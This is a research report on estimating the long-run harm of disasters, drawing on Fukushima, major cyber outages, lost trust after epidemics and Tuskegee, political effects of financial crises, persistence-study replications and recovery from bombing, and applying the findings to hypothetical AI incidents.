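*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines how those electricity prices affected death rates in 21 large cities. Prices rose at different times in different regions, and rose most where nuclear power had been heavily used, so the researchers could compare the effect of cold weather at higher and lower prices. A 10% price rise reduced electricity use by about 3% and made each hour below freezing about a third more deadly, mainly through heart disease and strokes. Prices had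 no clear effect on deaths in milder weather.

The table sets their estimates beside the figures they cite for radiation and evacuation. It leaves out deaths from the earthquake and tsunami.

| Cause | Deaths | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 130 | All future years | Projection |
| Evacuation | 1,232 | To March 2015 | Newspaper tally |
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities | 1,280 | 2011–2014 | Statistical estimate |
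| Higher electricity prices, all Japan | Over 4,500 | 2011–2014 | Extrapolation from the cities |

The abstract of the original 2019 working paper concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. The abstracts of the journal version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), and the working paper's 2022 revision leave out that comparison. Both versions still make the claim in the main text, so the omission isn't a retraction.

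Whether the claim holds depends on whether evacuation deaths count as part of the accident. Price-related deaths in the 21 cities far outnumber the projected radiation deaths, but they fall slightly short of radiation and evacuation deaths combined (1,362). When evacuation deaths are included, the comparison supports the claim only with the national figure, which rests on the strong assumption that people elsewhere had the same weather and responded to prices and cold in the same way. The price effect appears only below freezing, and the northern city of Sapporo has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, compared with about 40 in the cities around Tokyo. Northern households also use more kerosene for heating.

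Both death tolls kept growing. The newspaper's count of evacuation deaths reached 1,368 a year later, and electricity prices after 2014 stayed at least 10% above their level before the accident. The estimate of deaths from higher prices also omits deaths from the extra air pollution. The evidence suggests that the shutdown killed roughly as many people as the evacuation, or more, and that both killed far more than radiation is likely to.

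Most of this harm therefore came from how people responded to the accident. The responses weren't necessarily mistakes, since more people would have received dangerous doses of radiation without an evacuation, and the shutdown may have prevented a second accident. But they make the total-to-immediate ratio for Fukushima depend partly on Japanese energy policy. If the government had restarted its safest reactors within a year, the ratio would probably have been lower.

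The same could happen after an AI incident. If a faulty diagnostic system killed 20 patients and a government responded by banning all such systems for ten years, the ban could cause more deaths than the fault if the other systems worked well, or save lives if they had the same fault. An estimate of lasting damage needs an explicit assumption about the response, and ideally separate totals for a mild response and a severe one.

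### Digital failures that people repaired quickly

The largest digital failures of the past decade caused losses in the billions of dollars, but most services returned within days or weeks.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released destructive software called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. A White House estimate, reported by the magazine *Wired*, put the damage at $10 billion, or about 0.01% of world output that year. The shipping company Maersk estimated its own loss at up to $300 million. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days, partly through luck. According to *Wired*, a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline, which preserved the only surviving copy of essential network data.

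Much of the attack's damage reached firms that the software never infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva estimated that customers of the infected firms lost about four times as much profit as those firms did. Some customers also moved to new suppliers. This can permanently hurt the firm that loses the business, but the economy as a whole loses much less.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. About 99% of the affected systems were running again within ten days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines put its cost at about $500 million.

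The disruption from the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare lasted longer. The company, part of UnitedHealth, processes a large share of American medical claims, and when it shut down its systems, hospitals and doctors stopped receiving payments. Pharmacies recovered within weeks, but some claims services took until November. UnitedHealth estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, about three-quarters of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delayed approval for treatment.

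Some effects of that attack remained a year later. UnitedHealth had lent medical practices billions of dollars to keep them open, and in 2025 some practices were struggling to repay the loans. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people, and nobody can make stolen medical records private again.

There is little other evidence about any of these failures after the first year. This does not prove full recovery, because the deaths that Young and Hsiang attribute to storms went unnoticed for decades. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage mostly lacked the possible causes of a long aftermath. Few people lost their homes or jobs, and engineers could restore most systems from copies.

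### Which events have long aftermaths

Lasting policy change has the clearest link to lasting harm. Japanese electricity prices stayed high while most reactors were shut, and researchers could trace the effect of that policy through higher prices and less heating to more deaths. Policy is also, in principle, the easiest cause to reverse.

The Japanese study is also good evidence that lost income can cause deaths, since a higher electricity bill leaves a household with less to spend on everything else. The Change Healthcare loans are a possible digital example, because a practice in debt may cut staff long after its computers are working again.

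Damaged health care clearly raises deaths for months, as it did after Maria, but it is less certain whether it does so for years. New Orleans lost much of its hospital capacity after Katrina, yet the studies of its older residents found no lasting rise in mortality.

Displacement has the least consistent effect. The Fukushima evacuation caused more than 1,200 deaths, while some of those who left New Orleans may have lived longer because they moved. The effect may depend on who moves and where they go, since moving a frail patient out of a hospital in an emergency is more dangerous than settling in a city where people are healthier.

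For an AI incident, these features are more informative than the type of system that failed. If an AI-assisted attack stopped a power grid for three days and engineers restarted it from backups, the CrowdStrike outage would be a reasonable model for the aftermath. If the attack destroyed large transformers that take a year to replace, Hurricane Maria would be a better model, because hospitals would lose reliable power and many people would lose their income or leave.

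## Trust and politics after epidemics, crises and scandals

People who live through a large epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 have less confidence in governments, leaders and elections for well over a decade afterwards. Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) found this in *The Political Scar of Epidemics* by combining an international disaster database with Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018.

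For each person, the study calculated the average share of the country's population affected by epidemics over the eight years when that person was 18 to 25. Psychologists call these the "impressionable years" because political attitudes formed then tend to last. The study then compared people of different ages in the same country, adjusting for income, education, birth year and the usual changes in attitudes with age.

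The table shows the loss, in percentage points, for someone with the highest exposure in the data compared with someone who had none. About half of all respondents expressed confidence or approval on each question.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Strictest comparison | Extra loss under a weak government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government | −5.1 | −1.6 | −12.9 |
| Approval of the country's leader | −6.2 | −1.9 | −3.5 (not significant) |
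| Confidence in honest elections | −7.2 | −3.8 | −9.6 |

The strictest comparison uses only people whom Gallup surveyed in the same country and year. They had the same government and had lived through the same epidemics, but at different ages. The comparison therefore measures only the extra effect on people who were young during an epidemic, and leaves out any loss of confidence that all ages shared.

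The highest exposure is extreme, with epidemics leaving an average of 3.2% of the population needing emergency help in each of the eight years. More than half of the respondents had no exposure, and at the average exposure of 0.2%, the main estimate implies that confidence in the government falls by only 0.3 points. When Eichengreen and colleagues looked at large epidemics separately, they found clear effects only for roughly the top 2% of exposures, so small outbreaks seem to have no lasting political effect.

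### How long the loss lasts

Repeating the analysis on people aged 26 to 35, then 27 to 36, and so on, shows how long the effect lasts. In the youngest group, it was up to four times the average for all ages. It stayed about the same until roughly 15 years after the epidemic, then faded, and had nearly vanished by 19 years. This pattern doesn't fit the present-value formula, which assumes that the loss fades at a constant rate.

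Older people also lose confidence, but they seem to regain it. In the two years after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in a country, approval of the leader fell by more than 6 points across the whole population, and the young reacted no more strongly than anyone else. The difference appeared later, because only the young kept their low opinion. Polls taken in the first two years therefore can't show how much of a loss will last.

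The loss also affects political behavior. People with high exposure were less likely to have voted in a recent national election and more likely to have signed a petition or joined a peaceful demonstration.

Confidence fell more under weak governments, which suggests that people are reacting to how their government handled the epidemic. A government counts as "weak" if it is in the bottom half of a rating of unity, legislative strength and popular support. No international data exist on how quickly governments responded to most past epidemics, so the researchers checked COVID-19 and found that stronger governments had introduced measures sooner. This evidence is indirect, but it fits their finding that diseases that don't spread between people, such as cancer and diabetes, had no comparable effect on confidence.

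The whole effect comes from democracies. People in autocracies may expect less from their governments, or may be afraid to tell a pollster what they think. It is unclear whether the effect is larger in rich or poor countries. *The political scar of epidemics* (Saka, 2021), which summarizes an earlier draft for general readers, reported a larger effect in middle- and high-income countries, but the final version of the study reports a larger one in low-income countries.

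### Social trust after the 1918 influenza

The Gallup study found no loss of *social trust*, the belief that most other people can be trusted. Aassve, Alfani and colleagues concluded in *Epidemics and Trust* that the 1918 influenza did reduce social trust, and they argue that survivors passed their distrust on to their children and grandchildren.

No surveys of trust exist from 1918, so the researchers used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that asks people whether most others can be trusted and which country their family came from. If parents pass some of their trust on to their children, the answers of people whose ancestors left Italy before 1918 partly reflect Italian attitudes before the pandemic, while the answers of people whose ancestors left later partly reflect attitudes after it.

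The survey doesn't record when each family arrived, so Aassve and colleagues estimated this from the respondent's birth year, assuming 25 years between generations. The earlier-arrival group consists of respondents born by 1918 if their parents immigrated, by 1943 if their grandparents did, and by 1968 for the next generation. It has 10,107 people and the later group has 4,901, with families from 18 countries.

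They then estimated average trust for each country before and after 1918, adjusting for respondents' age, income, education and religion, and compared the change with the country's influenza death rate. Each extra death per 1,000 inhabitants was associated with a fall in trust of 1.4 percentage points. The average death rate was 7.4 per 1,000, which implies a very large loss for a typical country, about 10 points from a starting level of less than 50%.

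The result rests on only 36 trust estimates, two for each of 18 countries, and some of those come from as few as 25 respondents. Mexico is an outlier, with a very high death rate and a fall in estimated trust from 47% to 28%. But the finding held without Mexico, and also when the analysis was limited to the 12 countries with at least 50 respondents in each period. The countries that influenza hit hardest were not already losing trust in the decades before 1918.

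A harder problem is that different sorts of people may have emigrated before and after 1918. If trusting people became less likely to leave the worst-hit countries, the descendants of emigrants from those countries would look less trusting even if nobody's attitudes had changed. Aassve and colleagues acknowledge they can't test this directly. They think any such bias would probably make the descendants look more trusting instead, because other research suggests that trusting people follow health advice and are less likely to be infected.

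### Why the two results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the Gallup surveys had no direct question about trusting other people. Eichengreen and colleagues based their finding of "no effect on social trust" on two proxies, whether respondents had friends or relatives they could count on and whether they had helped a stranger in the past month. Both can be true of someone who still thinks that most people would cheat them.

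The comparisons also detect different changes. If an epidemic lowered trust equally among young and old people in a country, a comparison between countries would show the fall but a comparison between age groups would not.

The scale of an epidemic could also matter. The disaster database includes outbreaks that killed as few as ten people, while the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million. The influenza also gave people reason to fear their neighbours. Aassve and colleagues cite a Red Cross report that sick people in rural Kentucky were starving because healthy people were too frightened to go near them. The effect on trust was larger in countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, at 2.2 points for each death per 1,000. They attribute this to newspapers there being free of wartime censorship, so people knew how bad the epidemic was.

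The Gallup study is the better guide for estimating how much an engineered pandemic would damage confidence in governments, because it uses far more data and the data come from people who lived through the events. The 1918 result is a reason to include a loss of social trust in a severe scenario, but it is a weak basis for estimating the size of that loss.

### Voting after financial crises

Election records go back further than surveys. In *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected results from more than 800 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014, and data on over 100 financial crises. In the five years after a crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about a third on average, which would take a 6% share to about 8%. The far left did not gain to the same extent.

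Governing also became harder, as governments' share of the vote shrank and parliaments split into more parties. Anti-government demonstrations almost tripled between the five years before a crisis and the five years after it, while riots doubled and general strikes rose by at least a third.

Most of these political effects were temporary. Ten years after a crisis, far-right votes, government vote shares and the fragmentation of parliament were no longer statistically different from their historical averages, and only the number of parties remained higher. But output is on average still well below its pre-crisis trend ten years after a banking crisis. Voters seem to stop punishing governments long before the economy recovers the lost output, if it ever does.

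But an average return to normal can hide the worst cases. Vote shares can return to earlier levels while a law, court appointment or war that followed from one election remains. A country that stops holding free elections, as Germany did in 1933, no longer has a meaningful vote share to measure. The ten-year figure is therefore a fair guide to how long voters stay angry, but a much poorer guide to how long the consequences last.

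Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) report in the journal version of *Going to extremes* that ordinary recessions and severe economic shocks outside finance were not followed by the political changes that follow financial crises. One explanation they offer is that people see a financial crisis as somebody's fault but an oil shock as bad luck. Bank bailouts, which are highly unpopular, may also play a part.

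Other research gives more weight to the economy itself. *The predictability of political extremism*, a review by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, covers several such studies. One study of 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 found that extremist parties gained little from a single bad year but a lot from a depression that lasted for years. Another study of rich countries from 1970 to 2002 found that each percentage point of lost growth added about a percentage point to the vote share of right-wing and nationalist parties. If these results are right, a long slump can radicalise voters even when no bank has failed.

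The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI incidents. Suppose an AI-assisted attack closed a country's banks for a week and the economy recovered within months. The political effect should be small if it depends on the depth and length of the crisis, but it could be large if it depends on blame, particularly if the government had ignored warnings or used public money to rescue the company responsible.

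### When an institution abuses trust

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service monitored hundreds of poor black men living around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how syphilis developed. Most of the men had the disease. Its doctors deceived the men about their treatment and withheld penicillin, which had become the standard cure by the mid-1940s. A journalist exposed the study in July 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, estimated how the 1972 news of the Tuskegee study affected people who had never been part of it. They expected the effect to be largest among those who most resembled the victims, so they combined three comparisons: black men aged 45 to 74 with white men or black women, the years before 1972 with the years after, and places near Tuskegee with places farther away.

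After the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, black men living closer to Tuskegee saw doctors less. For each standard deviation closer they lived, they made about one fewer outpatient visit a year, a drop of 20% to 30%. Their death rates rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to black women. From this, Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure cut the life expectancy of a 45-year-old black man by up to 1.4 years, or about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980.

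If correct, this is one of the largest known health effects of lost trust, and almost none of it would appear in a count of the study's victims. Critics have doubted it from the start. *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, a post on the Incidental Economist blog, argued that black women would very likely have shared the men's distrust. It also noted that a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where care could have got worse for many other reasons.

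Alsan and Wanamaker had partly anticipated the second objection. They found the same pattern when they looked only within the South, and did not find it when they compared black women with white women. But the comparison of women makes the first objection harder to answer, because it confirms that the women did not respond to the news. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that women had more contact with doctors through childbirth, and so had more experience of their own to weigh against it.

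*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reassessment in *Econ Journal Watch*, goes further. It argues that the original analysis used unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and provides no credible evidence of a rise in deaths. The scandal may still have done harm, since people can distrust doctors without dying sooner, but the 1.4-year figure is too contested to use as a standard estimate of the harm from a medical scandal.

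In the second case, the CIA organised a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as cover for trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living there. The story came out in July 2011, after American forces had killed him, and the Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccines and vaccinators. In *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation increase in that support.

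The Pakistani estimate relies on fewer inferences than the Tuskegee one because it covers only vaccinations, not deaths. But it can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda. Without the propaganda, the same disclosure might have done much less damage.

### Turning lost trust into deaths or money

A fall in trust kills people only if it changes what they do and the change is dangerous. An estimate of the deaths needs a number for each step:

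Extra deaths a year = people who lose trust × share who give up a service × added yearly risk from going without it

Suppose the hospital attack described earlier made 100,000 people lose confidence in the region's hospitals. If one in ten of them stopped treatment for high blood pressure, and stopping raised the risk of death by 2 in 1,000 a year, there would be 20 extra deaths a year. If only one in fifty stopped, there would be 4. Surveys of trust measure how many people lose confidence but not how many of them stop treatment, which changes the estimate here by a factor of five.

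The total also depends on how long the loss of trust lasts. If people stayed away for 15 years, as the epidemic results suggest some might, 20 deaths a year would add up to 300. If the loss of trust had a half-life of two years, the total would be about 58. The 160 later deaths in the example already include those from the first five years, so only deaths after that would add to the estimate.

The best evidence for the middle step, from lost trust to changed behaviour, is about vaccines. *Revenge of the experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021) used a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. Those with the highest exposure to epidemics at ages 18 to 25 were 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists, against an average of 76%. They were also more negative about vaccines and less likely to have had their children vaccinated. The survey doesn't establish how many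 vaccinations are lost for each point of trust, because the epidemic could have changed attitudes and behaviour separately. Not every missed vaccination leads to a death either, because the child may never be exposed to the disease.

The Tuskegee research can't provide such a rate either, even if its estimate of deaths is right. Its evidence on distrust comes from a 1998 survey, about 25 years after the disclosure, with no earlier measurement for comparison.

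Converting trust into money is harder still. Aassve and colleagues cite research that links high trust to economic growth, but findings based on differences between countries that have lasted for generations may not apply to a fall that may last 15 years. Economic losses can also lower trust. In the Gallup study, people with the highest exposure to epidemics earned about 5% less in later life and were 3 percentage points less likely to have a job, and the researchers suggest that these setbacks may partly explain their distrust. If so, adding a price for the distrust to the lost earnings would count some of the damage twice.

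Some losses are best left in their own units. If the share of adults with confidence in elections falls by 5 percentage points for 15 years in a country with 10 million adults, the loss is 7.5 million person-years of confidence. An analyst can compare that with the same figure for another incident, even though nobody can say how many deaths it equals.

Lower trust isn't always harmful. Black Americans who trusted the Public Health Service less after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed in 1972 had learned something true about the agency. Their loss of trust did damage only if it led them to go without useful care. An estimate that counted all lost trust as harm would imply that exposing the study was worse than continuing it.

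### Does the damage fall on whoever people blame?

Much of the evidence fits the idea that people lose trust only in the institution at fault. If so, the damage would be easier to predict and probably easier to repair. The epidemics in the Gallup study lowered confidence in governments, leaders, elections and public health systems, but not in the army, banks or the media. In the 2018 survey, people lost trust in scientists but not in science, doctors or nurses. Most of that loss was among people with little scientific education, who may have taken public disagreements between experts as a sign of dishonesty.

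A good government response can even raise trust. Eichengreen and colleagues cite research on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 that found trust in the government and police rose more in regions with more cases, especially where the authorities had responded well.

The 1918 influenza fits this pattern less well. Aassve and colleagues found lower trust in medicine, which had failed to contain or cure the disease, but not in the army. However, the largest claimed loss was of trust in other people, who were hardly to blame for catching influenza. They also found no effect on trust in the federal government, but this is weak evidence because the question was about the American government, and these families had lived through the epidemic under European or other foreign governments.

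Pakistan is the clearest exception, because the CIA carried out the deception but ordinary vaccination programmes lost the public's cooperation. The Tuskegee findings, if they hold, show the same pattern, since one federal agency ran the study and men then avoided doctors who had nothing to do with it. In both cases, people could avoid clinics but had no way to punish the agency responsible by avoiding it.

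None of these studies included a question about whom people blamed. The researchers inferred blame from where trust fell, which makes the claim partly circular. A safer claim is that the damage falls on whatever people connect with the harm and still have to deal with. After a fatal error by a diagnostic AI system, that may well be the hospital, whose patients have probably never heard of the company that built the software.

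## Replications of long-run studies and cases of full recovery

The estimates of lost trust after the 1918 influenza and lost lives after the Tuskegee disclosure compare places or peoples that an event affected strongly with others it affected less. Economists have used the same approach to trace modern incomes and attitudes back to slave trading, medieval pogroms and the use of the plough. Since 2019, re-analyses have cast doubt on much of that work. Studies of bombed cities and districts have also found nearly complete recovery from enormous destruction. Both sets of findings are reasons to lower estimates of lasting damage, but the size of the reduction depends on the kind of study and event.

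### How random maps can seem to explain each other

Neighbouring places resemble each other. Rich towns tend to lie near other rich towns, and people in adjacent valleys often share a religion. Statisticians call this *spatial autocorrelation*.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) shows why similarity between neighbouring places causes trouble by treating the incomes of towns as heights on a map. Neighbouring towns have similar incomes, so the map has broad hills and valleys, as would a map of medieval heresy trials. Each map has only a few hills and valleys, so there is a good chance that the hills on one happen to line up with the hills, or the valleys, on the other. A standard statistical test then shows a strong relationship between two unrelated things.

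Kelly tested this with pairs of randomly generated maps, each with values at the same 200 points. A standard test should find a false relationship in about 5% of pairs. It found one in about 20% when the resemblance between places faded out over a tenth of the map's width, and in nearly half when it faded out over three-tenths.

*Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020) applied three basic checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known ones were no longer statistically significant.

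Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, re-examined 30 studies using more demanding tests than Kelly's first paper of the same title. Their placebo test replaced the historical variable, such as the number of people taken as slaves, with random noise that had a similar spatial pattern. If a study's method is sound, the noise should look significant about 5% of the time, but in the typical study it looked significant 27% of the time.

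Their second test kept the real historical variable and replaced the modern outcome with a made-up one, consisting of a broad geographical trend plus noise. For 14 of the 30 original results, they could not rule out that the real outcome was also just trend and noise.

They then re-estimated all 30 results with a flexible control for location and wider margins of error, and only two remained significant at the 5% level. In most studies large enough to divide into regions, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction to the overall result, so an average from one set of places may not apply to another.

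These tests don't show that the effects are zero. The corrected method often divides the data into just four large blocks, so only a very strong relationship can pass. Conley and Kelly conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

### The defence of long-run effects

Voth (2020) argues in *Persistence* that long-run effects are real and that Kelly's first paper greatly exaggerated the problem. Voth co-wrote several of the studies and so has a stake in the dispute, but some of the objections are strong. Kelly had tested only the first and simplest result in each paper, before the researchers added controls for geography. One of the papers linked Protestantism to literacy in 19th-century Prussia. With Kelly's method, random noise outperformed the share of Protestants 56% of the time in the simplest version, but only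 1% of the time with full controls.

Conley and Kelly's tests largely answer this objection, because they use each study's fullest set of controls. In their test of the Prussian result, the estimated effect fell by only about a sixth, but the margin of error grew so much that a result this strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Readers can therefore no longer be sure that the effect exists.

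Voth also argues that economists already had an adequate correction for spatial autocorrelation. Conley devised it in 1999, and his simulations with Kelly show that it helps but still produces too many false positives when neighbouring places are very alike. The later statistical evidence therefore mostly favours the critics, though one of the two results that survived at the 5% level comes from a study of the Spanish Inquisition that Voth co-wrote.

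The more useful part of Voth's argument is about when long-run effects disappear. Medieval violence against Jews predicts persecution in German towns in the 1920s and 1930s, but less well in towns that had received many migrants in the 19th century and in old trading cities, where prejudice was bad for business. If this is right, attitudes last when the same families stay put and have nothing to lose by holding them.

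An effect can also be undetectable for decades and then appear. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683. According to research that Voth describes, the towns they attacked were no more right-wing than others for most of the 20th century. That changed after 2005, when a far-right party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union. Fixed geographical differences can't easily explain such a sudden change. A finding of "no effect" therefore applies only to the date of measurement. A politician could revive the memory of an AI incident long after its effects seemed to have ended.

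Sevilla re-ran analyses from seven well-known papers in a review also called *Persistence*, and is more cautious than Voth. Combining the strongest result from each paper gives a correlation of about 0.28, so a difference of one standard deviation in exposure to a historical event goes with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. Combining only the estimates from natural experiments, which come closer to measuring cause and effect, gives 0.11, which would account for only about 1% of the variation in the outcome.

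Even 0.11 may be too high. Sevilla calls the calculation naive, and it combines the sizes of the effects without their signs, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. Only two of the papers provided reasonably convincing evidence of cause and effect. The events were also very unlike an AI incident. The African slave trades lasted for about 500 years, and the Western church shaped European families for about a thousand, so 0.11 is a poor forecast of the effect of a week-long attack.

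Sevilla could not determine whether such effects fade. Among the seven papers, those that covered longer periods did not find smaller effects, but seven is too few to settle the question.

### Which crisis and epidemic studies are affected

One of the 30 studies that Conley and Kelly tested found that an 1854 cholera outbreak in London lowered rents for houses served by the contaminated water pump. The original result was highly significant, but with Conley and Kelly's controls for location, a result as strong would appear by chance about half the time. This test may be too strict, because all the houses were in one small neighbourhood and a flexible control for location can absorb part of a real effect. Even so, the finding is no longer good evidence that a short epidemic can affect a neighbourhood for years.

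The Tuskegee estimate is vulnerable to the same problem because distance from one town in Alabama is itself a broad geographical trend. The 1918 trust result is also vulnerable, since it depends on 18 countries, though it uses changes over time rather than levels. The estimate of vaccine refusal in Pakistan also uses changes, but support for Islamist parties is concentrated in particular regions, and anything else that got worse in those regions after 2011 would look like an effect of the CIA's ruse. The problem could also affect the finding that countries with larger falls in investment after 2008 had lower productivity years later, because neighbouring countries often had similar crises.

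Spatial autocorrelation is much less of a problem for studies that compare a country with its own past. Permanent differences between north and south can't explain why output falls in the year a bank fails and stays low. Kelly's 2020 corrections made margins of error wider for studies of a single date but narrower for studies that followed places over time. The estimates of output after banking crises and voting after financial crises mainly follow places over time. These estimates have a related weakness, because crises often strike many countries at once. Thirty banking crises in 2008 are closer to one event than to thirty independent ones, so the margins of error may still be too narrow.

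The research on epidemics and confidence in government is better protected against geographic confounding. Its strictest analysis compares people of different ages in the same country and year, so differences between countries cannot explain the results. The estimated losses of confidence are much smaller in that analysis than in the main one.

Young and Hsiang's cyclone study also compares each state with itself, but its test for false patterns may be weaker than it looks. They shuffled storms among states and dates, and Conley and Kelly warn that simple shuffling removes the similarity between neighbours. Real storms often hit several adjacent states in the same week. If some of the shuffles broke up those groups, the test would make chance patterns seem rarer than they are.

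### Japanese cities and Vietnamese districts after bombing

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed about 2.2 million buildings in 66 Japanese cities, almost half of the total. It killed some 300,000 people and left 40% of the cities' residents homeless. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein used this destruction to test whether a huge but temporary shock permanently changes the size of a city.

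The study compared 303 cities. The bombing had barely touched about 80% of them. For each city, the study used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much the war had reduced its population relative to other cities. It then measured whether the worst-hit cities grew faster afterwards. A coefficient of 0 would mean that a city regained none of its lost share of the population, and −1 that it regained all of it.

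The estimate for 1947 to 1960 was −1.05, so the typical city had fully recovered its relative size within 15 years of the war. Some bombed cities had been growing quickly before the war, which could exaggerate the recovery. Allowing for this lowers the estimated recovery to about three-quarters by 1960, but it was still complete by 1965. Spatial autocorrelation is unlikely to explain the result, because the margin of error on the first estimate would have to be more than five times as wide to include no recovery.

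A follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), found that bombed cities typically regained even the particular industries they had before the war.

Vietnam suffered the most intense bombing campaign in military history. In *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland compared 584 districts, using American military records of where the bombs fell. Heavily bombed districts might have differed from others before the war, so Miguel and Roland also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, which partly determined how heavily it was bombed. They found that the bombing had no robust effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002. The replication files include a later correction to the recorded locations of districts, so the corrected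 version is the better source for exact estimates.

Kelly's criticism applies to the Vietnam study as well, because a finding of no effect is also less certain than it appears if the margins of error are too narrow. The bigger limitation of both studies is that they compare places within one country. If the war made every district of Vietnam poorer to the same degree, the comparison would find no effect. A Japanese city could likewise regain its share of the population while the whole country was poorer than it would have been. And when newcomers replace a city's dead, only the size of its population has recovered.

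The same method would miss much of the damage from an AI incident that struck a whole country at once. It would work better for an attack on one region.

### Why these places recovered

Geography is one explanation for full recovery. A harbour or a river crossing is still there after a fire, so people and firms have the same reasons to return. Japan's population has been concentrated in much the same regions for over a thousand years. The correlation between regional population densities in 725 and in 1998 is 0.60. When the advantages of a place are this stable, the effects of a disaster are likely to be short-lived.

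Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960. Government reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses records for individual city blocks in Hiroshima and finds that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of activity within five years. Observed advantages of the location did not explain this. According to Yamagishi (2023), who presented the work, the rebuilding depended on the benefits of being near other people and firms, and on the expectation that the centre would recover. Shopkeepers who expected customers to return had a reason to reopen, and the reopened shops then helped attract customers.

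If recovery depends on geography, a region hit by an AI incident should return to normal without much help once its ports and banks reopen. If it depends on expectations, the same region could fail to recover because people expect everyone else to leave. Fear of a second attack alone might cause this, and a credible promise to rebuild could matter more than the money spent.

The bombing also stopped. Laos, which was bombed very heavily in the same war as Vietnam, is still one of the world's poorest countries. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of the bombing has held back its growth. Unexploded bombs are a likely reason, because they still make land dangerous to farm decades later. In this respect, an AI-assisted attack that ends when engineers close a security hole resembles the bombing of Japan, while a stolen model that criminals can keep using, or malicious code that nobody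 can fully remove, is more like the bombs left in Laos.

### Subtracting the gains from reform

Some disasters lead to reforms that save more than was lost. More than 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, and only nine banks failed in 1934. Insured depositors no longer had to rush to withdraw their savings at the first rumour of trouble. Insurance was not the only reason failures fell, because the weakest banks had already closed and the economy was recovering. Insurance can also lead banks to take more risks, and the failure of American savings institutions in the 1980s cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

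Aviation has a similar history. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later, Congress created a single federal agency to manage American airspace and set safety rules.

An estimate of lasting damage has to subtract gains like these, because without the event the reform would have come later or not at all. The size of the gain depends on how much sooner the reform came. Suppose the new aviation agency prevented 50 deaths a year, and Congress would have created it three years later anyway as jet traffic grew. The collision then saved 150 lives by bringing the agency forward. It killed 128 people, so the net toll would be below zero. If Congress would have acted only one year later, the gain would be 50 lives and the net toll 78.

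Nobody knows how long a reform would have taken without the disaster, so analysts should report the harm and the gain as separate figures. A single net figure would also wrongly credit a company whose faulty system killed 128 people with saving lives that Congress later saved.

Benefits that come very late add almost nothing to an estimate of lasting damage. Roman towns in Britain collapsed after the legions left, while those in France survived. According to research that Voth reviews, the towns that later grew up in Britain were more often on coasts and rivers, where trade was easier, while French towns stayed in worse locations for centuries. The people who lived through the collapse gained nothing from these better locations. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit 500 years away counts for less than a millionth of its size.

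### The events that nobody studies

Researchers tend to choose events that seem to have had lasting effects, and journals tend to prefer papers that find such effects. Voth notes that few papers on long-run effects report a precise estimate of zero. For example, there are good reasons to expect that places where people once persecuted witches treat women worse today, but Voth knew of no paper that showed this. Researchers may well have looked and found nothing.

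The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. With 20 historical events and 20 modern outcomes, there are 400 pairs to test, and about 20 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if no event had any effect. Voth suggests that researchers register their hypotheses before they look at the data.

Small samples add a further bias. When the data are noisy, only an overestimate is large enough to count as significant, so the published figure is too high even if the effect is real. Sevilla calculated that a study of this kind on the slave trades and income would exaggerate the true effect by a factor of about three on average. The factor was about nine for a study of the plough and women's work, and close to one for most of the other papers.

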